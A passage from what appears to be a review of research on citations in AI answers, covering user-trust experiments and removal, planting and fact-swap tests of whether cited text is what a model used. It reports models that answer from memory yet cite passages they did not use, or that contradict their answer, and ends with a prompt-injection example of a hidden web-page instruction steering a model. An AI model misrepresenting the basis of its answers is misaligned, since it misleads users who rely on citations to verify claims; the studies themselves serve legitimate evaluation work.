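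The 0.268 penalty for random citations is hard to explain. A random citation looked exactly like a relevant one until someone pointed at it, and people did so for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%). For these checks to lower the average rating by 0.268, each would have had to lower an answer's rating by nearly 3 points. Yet the checked answers with random citations were rated only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations. Ding and colleagues also found no drop in trust on the questions that followed a check.

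Some of the penalty may therefore reflect chance differences between the people in the two groups. If so, random citations may have raised trust nearly as much as relevant ones, as the abstract claims. The simple averages are compatible with this. Answers with citations were rated about 0.4 points higher than those without (8.10 on average with one citation and 8.17 with five), while the model's estimates for relevant and random citations imply a gap of only about 0.28.

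People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked, though "checking" only meant seeing the web address, not reading the page. Ding and colleagues explain this with the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, people checked because they were already suspicious. But they could check before giving their rating, so seeing the address may have lowered their trust instead.

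Kim and colleagues' results leave the same question open. People who opened a link rated the answer's justification lower than people who did not (4.58 versus 5.08 out of 7).

### Trust in AI search results

Li and Aral's experiment on trust was much larger, with 4,927 US adults. Everyone saw responses from Google's AI to the same nine queries, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated whether each response was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The responses included links to references for 785 participants and had no links for 814.

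Links significantly increased trust and people's willingness to share the response with a friend. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. The effect on trust was significant for only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI.

Li and Aral also report that invalid references increased trust as much as valid ones. In seven of the nine responses, they replaced just one reference with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. They left the other two responses alone because Google's own references there already included invented ones. The result therefore shows that one bad reference among several did not noticeably reduce trust, as one would expect if few people open links. The experiment did not test answers whose references were all invented.

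Warnings had the opposite effect to links. Another group saw orange marks on statements for which Google might have found conflicting evidence or none. These marks lowered trust, even when green marks elsewhere in the response showed that Google had found similar content. But Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment showed that people don't always catch more errors with the design they trust more.

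In Li and Aral's study, people who trusted the AI responses more also clicked more and spent less time on each task. We can't tell from this whether trusting people check sources more often, because the analysis combines all the groups that saw AI responses, and most of these people had no references to click on. The result therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the study by Ding and colleagues, where trust was lower among people who checked citations.

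Neither Li and Aral nor Ding and colleagues varied whether the answers were right, so their results can't show whether citations expose wrong answers (claim 2).

### When people have to judge the evidence

The dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues made the sources much harder to ignore. Their system, CORA, searches medical guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model answer from the passages it finds. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions.

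The physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages and had to judge whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer. Finally, they could change their own answer. The researchers hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook so that a source's reputation would not influence the ratings.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the citations, because no group saw CORA's answers without them. Some of the improvement may also have come from a second chance to think.

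The ratings do show how well perceived support separates right answers from wrong ones. Three physicians rated each of 192 questions, and Chanda and colleagues counted an answer as supported if at least two of them found a supporting passage. These are the numbers of answers, reconstructed from the paper's percentages:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 143 | 11 |
| Not supported | 25 | 13 |

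Someone who accepted only supported answers would catch 13 of the 24 errors (54%) and would also reject 25 of the 168 right answers (15%). Perceived support therefore helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but nearly half of the wrong answers had it too.

How much should it change someone's mind? Before anyone looks at the passages, the odds that CORA is right are 168 to 24, or 7 to 1. To find the odds for a supported answer, we multiply by how much more common support is among right answers than among wrong ones:

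7 × (143/168) / (11/24) = 13

The chance that CORA is right rises from 87.5% to 92.9% when its answer has support, and drops to 65.8% when it doesn't. Finding no support is more informative, because most of CORA's answers were right and had support.

The most striking results concern the cases where the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right. Chanda and colleagues used the two measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, this time dividing the cases by whether the physician had judged at least one passage to be supportive:

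| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to CORA's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Right at first, kept own answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians were more than twice as likely to adopt CORA's correct advice when they saw support for its answer. But when CORA was wrong, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases with support, compared with 2 of 25 without it.

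This doesn't establish that the citations misled the physicians, because they rated the support themselves instead of having the researchers assign it. They also saw CORA's answer before they rated the passages. A physician already persuaded by the answer might have rated its passages more generously, despite the reminders to keep the two questions apart. The change of mind would then have caused the higher rating.

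The groups were also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is wide, from 17% to 53%. Chance is very unlikely to explain the whole difference from 92.0%, but the true difference could be much smaller or larger than the reported 57 points.

Chanda and colleagues fairly call the result a safety risk, but following supported advice was a good policy overall. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 cases where the physician saw support, so physicians who always switched to its answer would have been right in 84% of them. The actual physicians were right in 101, or 70%. However, always switching means giving up every right answer when CORA is wrong, and physicians could not recognise those cases from a rating of "supports".

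### Text on the right topic and text that settles the answer

So many wrong answers may have seemed supported because a passage can be about the right subject without establishing the answer. Support is *topical* if the passage is about the subject of the question, and *sufficient* if the passage contains what a person needs to decide that the answer is right and competing answers are wrong.

Sentence 7 gives the date the Lenn bridge opened, while sentence 3 ("Work on the piers began the next spring") is only on the same topic. A practical test of a cited sentence is to imagine it under a different answer. Sentence 3 would fit "3 May 1931" and "12 March 1932" equally well, so it can't help anyone choose between them.

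In medicine, it is harder to tell whether a passage supports an answer or is only on the same topic. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage may be about the right disease and the right drug and still lack the specific fact that makes the answer correct. One of their questions involved distinguishing two types of rosacea. A general passage about facial redness in rosacea would be on topic but might describe both types equally well.

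They argue that a passage that is merely on the same topic as the answer can be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look verified. This may explain the 15 cases where physicians abandoned a correct answer, but the paper doesn't report how many of the passages in those cases were merely topical.

Chanda and colleagues also say that no source could truly have supported a wrong answer. Sentence 4 is a counterexample, because it supports the plaque's wrong date. Some of the physicians may likewise have fully understood their passages but lacked other passages that would have corrected them.

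Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, tested what happens when people get a relevant passage that is not enough to check the answer. They used questions from HotpotQA that require two Wikipedia paragraphs. One question was which non-Swedish actress starred in the film *The Light Between Oceans*. The model answered "Alicia Vikander", and the paragraph about the film lists her in the cast. The answer is wrong because Vikander is Swedish, but someone who sees only this paragraph can't learn her nationality.

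The analysis covered 95 people, who each judged ten answers, three of them wrong. Some saw only the paragraph that contained the model's answer. Others also saw the missing background, such as the paragraph about Vikander. People accepted 61% of the wrong answers without the background and 47% with it (p = 0.01). They accepted about 88% of the right answers in both cases.

The background therefore helped people catch errors without making them more suspicious of right answers. This supports claim 2, although the rise in overall accuracy from 73% to 77% could be due to chance (p = 0.14). The researchers also knew in advance that the two paragraphs together were enough to check the answer, which a real system can't guarantee.

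Most people without the background accepted the answers, although they could have rejected them or said they were unsure. One participant noticed that a question about two games came with an article on only one of them, but still felt certain because the AI seemed to be right most of the time.

In another group, half of the added paragraphs were on topic but useless for checking the answer. The same people therefore judged some answers with a useful paragraph and others with a useless one:

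| Added paragraph | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 93% | 53% | 78% |
| On topic but useless | 74% | 60% | 65% |

The clearest effect of useless paragraphs was that people rejected more right answers. The difference on wrong answers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Chanda and colleagues describe a different problem, in which on-topic text makes people accept too much.

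The two accounts can both be right. People who notice that a passage doesn't settle the question may hold this against the answer, even when the answer is right, while the passage may persuade people who don't notice. The physicians who rated a passage as supportive judged that it contained enough to support the answer.

Even people given enough background text to check an answer accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Highlighting the sentences they needed made practically no difference, with 46% of wrong answers accepted. People were also more confident in their mistaken judgements with the background than without it (an average of 3.89 against 3.55 out of 5), though this difference did not meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

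## Whether the cited text is what the model used

Users can't tell from the screen whether a citation shows where an answer came from (claim 3), so researchers change the text the model receives and check whether and how its answer changes.

### Support without use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls it *post-rationalization* when a model answers from memory and then looks through the documents for something to cite. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a system finds documents and gives them to the model along with the question.) If someone asks for the capital of Germany and one of the documents says that it is Berlin, a citation of that document is correct whether or not the model needed it to answer.

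Some systems are designed to post-rationalize, writing the answer first and then searching for a source. A model that writes its answer and citations together may cite the text it used, but nothing guarantees this. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and helped cause the model to make it.

Agents that were assigned exam answers to defend showed that a convincing sentence can exist even for an answer that no model reached by reading that sentence.

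Text can also cause an answer without supporting it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *contributive* attribution, which finds the text that led to a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which finds text that backs it. If a model misreads sentence 7 and answers "12 March 1931", the sentence contributed to the answer but doesn't corroborate it.

### Removing the evidence

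The usual way to look for a cause is to take the evidence away. Let *p*(*a* | *C*) be the probability that the model gives to its answer *a* when it receives the whole text *C*, and let *E* be the supporting evidence. Two tests follow:

- necessity = *p*(*a* | *C*) − *p*(*a* | *C* without *E*)
- loss of sufficiency = *p*(*a* | *C*) − *p*(*a* | *E* alone)

Evidence is necessary if removing it makes the model's answer much less likely. It is sufficient if the answer stays about as likely when the model receives only that evidence. A sentence that is sufficient for the model may still not convince a careful person.

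Here are invented probabilities for the answer "12 March 1932" in three situations. In the first, the model gets the date from sentence 7. In the second, the passage has an eleventh sentence, "The first car crossed on opening day, 12 March 1932." In the third, the passage has only its ten sentences, but the model has memorised the date.

| Text the model receives | Date in one sentence | Date in two sentences | Date memorised |
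|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passage | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Sentence 7 alone | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Passage without sentence 7 | 2% | 90% | 90% |
| Passage without any sentence giving the date | 2% | 2% | 90% |

Sentence 7 passes the sufficiency test in all three columns, but its necessity is 88 percentage points in the first and zero in the other two. Removing sentence 11 alone would change nothing either, so testing one sentence at a time would suggest that the model used neither. Only removing both shows whether the model has two sources or none.

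DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) turned these tests into standard measures in *ERASER*. Their benchmark combines seven datasets, including part of FEVER, in which people had marked the text that justifies each answer. It scores the text a model selects on agreement with those marks and on the two removal tests. They call necessity "comprehensiveness", because low necessity can mean the selection missed other text the model relied on, as with the two dates.

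The two kinds of score can favour different methods. One method tested ranks words by attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. Another, LIME, makes many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness in all seven datasets, but attention agreed better with the human marks in five of them. On film reviews, for example, attention scored 0.417 for agreement and LIME 0.280, but removing the words LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by 0.187 on average, compared with 0.129 for attention. Someone who chose between them by how sensible the highlights looked would have picked attention, even though the words it ranked highest had less effect on the model's confidence.

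### Many removals at once

ContextCite, the method by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, deals with combinations of sentences by removing many at random:

1. Remove a random set of sentences, so that each sentence stays in about half of the time.
2. Measure the probability *p* that the model would still write the original statement.
3. Repeat this, typically 32 to 256 times.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the result from which sentences were present.

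The linear model has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where *v*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* was present and 0 if it was not. The weight *w*ᵢ is the sentence's score. The fitting procedure favours *sparse* solutions, in which most weights are zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 removals were enough for an example with 98 sentences about the weather in Antarctica. Two sentences mattered there, and removing both had about the effect of the two single removals added together.

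The effects of redundant sentences don't add up like this. Suppose the model gives "12 March 1932" a probability of 90% if at least one of the two sentences with the date is present and 2% if neither is. An ordinary linear fit gives both sentences the same large weight, which is better than the zero they get when each is removed on its own. But the fit predicts that removing one of them would lower the probability to about 66%, when it would stay at 90%.

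Cohen-Wang and colleagues measure such mistakes with the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). They remove new random sets of sentences, add up the scores of the sentences that remain, and compare these predictions with the measured probabilities:

LDS = rank correlation between predicted and measured effects of removal

A score of 1 means the predictions put all the removals in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than a random order. Say the predictions for four removals are 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the measured probabilities are 88%, 90%, 5% and 2%. The first two are in the wrong order, which gives an LDS of 0.8. The score doesn't depend on people's opinions, so a sentence nobody would find convincing can still contribute to a high LDS.

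### Removal tests as a reward

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the two removal tests to improve a model's own citations. With logarithms, the tests add up to a simple reward for citing evidence *E* after a statement *r*:

[log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)] + [log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)]
= log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

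The first bracket rewards necessity and the second rewards sufficiency. With the invented probabilities above, citing sentence 7 scores log(0.90 / 0.02) = 3.8 if no other sentence gives the date. If two sentences give it, citing one scores 0 and citing both scores 3.8, although a reader would need only one. If the model has memorised the date, every citation scores 0.

For each statement, the system samples ten citations and keeps the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce these citations instead of its original ones. Together, the two steps raised its citation score from 73.8 to 79.1 on a benchmark of questions about long documents.

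Chuang and colleagues want citations to show what the model used, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often they do. Its score combines citation recall and precision, with GPT-4o judging whether the cited sentences support each statement. The improvement therefore shows that citations chosen for their effect on the model also tend to be better support, which is useful to a reader.

### Matching people or matching the model

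A comparison from November 2026 shows how easy it is to confuse the two goals. In *UltraBERT-JEV*, Mohapatra (2026) trained a small model that chooses among fixed options without writing text, then added an *evidence head*, a component that highlights the sentences supporting the chosen option.

For four of the datasets, the head learned from sentences that people had marked as evidence. For most of the other training examples, a larger model proposed up to ten sets of sentences to support the correct answer, and Mohapatra kept the set with the highest SelfCite-style reward. That reward measured the sentences' effect on the larger model rather than on the small model that made the decisions. So the head learned to find good support for correct answers, regardless of what the small model had relied on.

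He compared it with ContextCite, with the model's average attention and with AT2, which learns how to weight attention so that it predicts the effects of removal. All four explained the same model:

| Method | Agreement with marked sentences | LDS | Milliseconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.25 | 0.09 | 69 |
| AT2 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 71 |
| ContextCite | 0.41 | 0.64 | 1,860 |
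| Evidence head | 0.55 | Not measured | 68 |

Agreement here is average precision, which is 1 if every sentence that people marked ranks above every sentence they didn't. The head scores 0.55 on agreement and ContextCite scores 0.41. ContextCite's 0.64 is its LDS, so it can't be compared with the head's 0.55. The head's lead comes from two of the four datasets. On a dataset about contracts, ContextCite was clearly better (0.52 against 0.28).

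ContextCite may have worked correctly despite the 0.41. If the model relies on sentences that people consider irrelevant, a method that correctly identifies those sentences will agree poorly with people. The head will then look better but hide the model's reliance on those sentences. Mohapatra states that he did not evaluate whether the head reflects what the model used.

### Planting words in the wrong passage

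Wallat and colleagues tested citations by adding text instead of removing it. They had Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then took a few words that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added them to the end of a different passage, and asked again. A bare name gives no information about the question, so a faithful model should ignore it.

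When the words reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered passage for them in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized.

That overstates the result. The experiment shows that matching words can lead the model to cite a passage, but the model may have taken its answer from the right passage and cited the wrong one. A model that answers from memory could also pass the test by continuing to cite the original passage. The trap worked 57% of the time, but the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower.

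*How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) supports the idea that matching words matter in another model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers copied internal values from one run of the model into another to find the components that determine whether it adds a citation. They report that adding a citation depends heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the answer and the passage mention the same person or thing.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model, and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited the passage about him. After they pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

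The control matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan selected these passages because the model had cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the planted words, the model cited them somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time. Without the control, that rate would look like widespread post-rationalization.

When the planted words were added to relevant passages that the model had not cited, the model then cited those passages in 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of cases on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and in 2.9% on one based on web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but the model, the prompt and the counting rules all differed.

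Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents from 2025 that other researchers had trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Two did about as well as the original model and one did slightly worse. With these sample sizes, an improvement of seven percentage points or more would probably have shown up. So rewarding correct answers did not noticeably teach the agents to cite what they used, at least when all the models received the same five passages and the agents could not search.

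### Swapping facts

A more direct test for memory is to change the fact. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, took a value that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. In the bridge passage, the 1932 date in sentence 7 might become 12 March 1957. A model that follows the text would then answer "1957", so one that still answers "1932" has relied on memory.

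Across five sizes of Qwen2.5, the share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which has about 15 billion parameters. It was 15.7% for the one version of Llama 3.1 tested, even though that model is about half as large.

These rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For the largest Qwen model, the rate was 8.5% when the false date was 2 to 5 years from the true one, 13.3% for 18 to 40 years (the standard setting) and 17.6% for 120 to 200 years. About a quarter of this model's answers repeated the false date but also included the true one and a warning that the source looked wrong. The test therefore measures whether the model follows the text or its memory when the two disagree. When they agree, as they usually do for a well-known fact, the model may be using both.

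In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of answers from memory had a citation, about the same share as answers from the text. These citations pointed to text that gave a different date, since the true date no longer appeared in any passage.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory automatically, using a language model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim. It did no better than chance. It missed contradictions that a person would see at once, such as between "1932" and a passage that says "1957". They argue that this failure is unavoidable because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That may be true in ordinary use, but it doesn't explain this result, because the swap had removed the agreement.

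Removing one passage at a time did little better. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.54 and 0.67 at telling answers drawn from memory apart from answers drawn from the text, as the invented probabilities would suggest. A model that has memorized the opening date will give it with or without sentence 7, even if it did use the sentence. The best approach compared the model's probabilities at the exact word in dispute with and without any passages, and scored 0.79 on average. Abbas and colleagues consider even this too inaccurate to act on, because it measures what the model had memorized rather than what it used.

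All these tests used open models from 2024 or agents built on them, so the rates for current commercial assistants could be quite different. If larger models memorize more, they may answer from memory more often, but a trend across models of up to 15 billion parameters is weak evidence about much larger ones.

### Who needs a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues argue that support alone isn't enough to justify trust in an answer. Abbas and colleagues agree, and say that a passage gives the reader no confirmation of a claim if the model didn't use that passage to produce it, even when the passage supports the claim. Fok and Weld hold that for a single decision, what matters is whether the person can verify the answer.

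Someone checking one answer doesn't need to know whether the model used the cited text. A sentence from a reliable county history is good evidence for the bridge's opening date either way. The person needs text that settles the question and some assurance that nothing else in the source contradicts it, and a citation doesn't guarantee either of these just because the model used the cited text.

One-sided evidence can still mislead this person. The remedy is to search for contrary evidence too, which a system can do without any information about what caused the answer.

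Knowing which sentences led to the answer can still help with checking, because it can lead the reader to one that the model misread. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea with a model as the checker. Llama-3-8B was better at telling whether its own answers were right when given only the sentences that ContextCite ranked highest than when given the whole text. They did not compare these sentences with an equally short set chosen because it supported the answer, so the benefit may have come from having less to read.

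The case for faithfulness seems stronger in law and medicine, where, as Wallat and colleagues point out, documents can be too complex for a simple check. A patient who can't judge whether a guideline supports a dose might at least want to know that the model used the guideline. But a model can use a guideline and still misinterpret it. Faithfulness would help this patient only if answers drawn from documents are right more often than answers from memory and the system can distinguish the two. None of these tests measured whether people catch more errors when citations are faithful.

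Predicting what a model will do next requires knowing whether it used the text it cites. Suppose the county discovers that the bridge opened in 1934 and corrects its history. A library whose assistant cites that history would expect the answer to change, but an assistant that had memorised the old date might keep giving it and cite the corrected page. Abbas and colleagues tested a similar change by swapping dates for ones 2 to 5 years away, and the two models they tested this way kept the old date in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases. Checking the citation before the county's correction would not have revealed that the assistant was relying on memory, because the answer and the page agreed.

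Correcting a model also requires knowing which text it used. An engineer who wants to stop a wrong answer has to know whether to fix a document, the search or the model itself, and a sentence chosen because it supports the answer may have had nothing to do with the error. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give an example in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page to control the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential text more than 95% of the time, so an engineer could use it to find what to remove.
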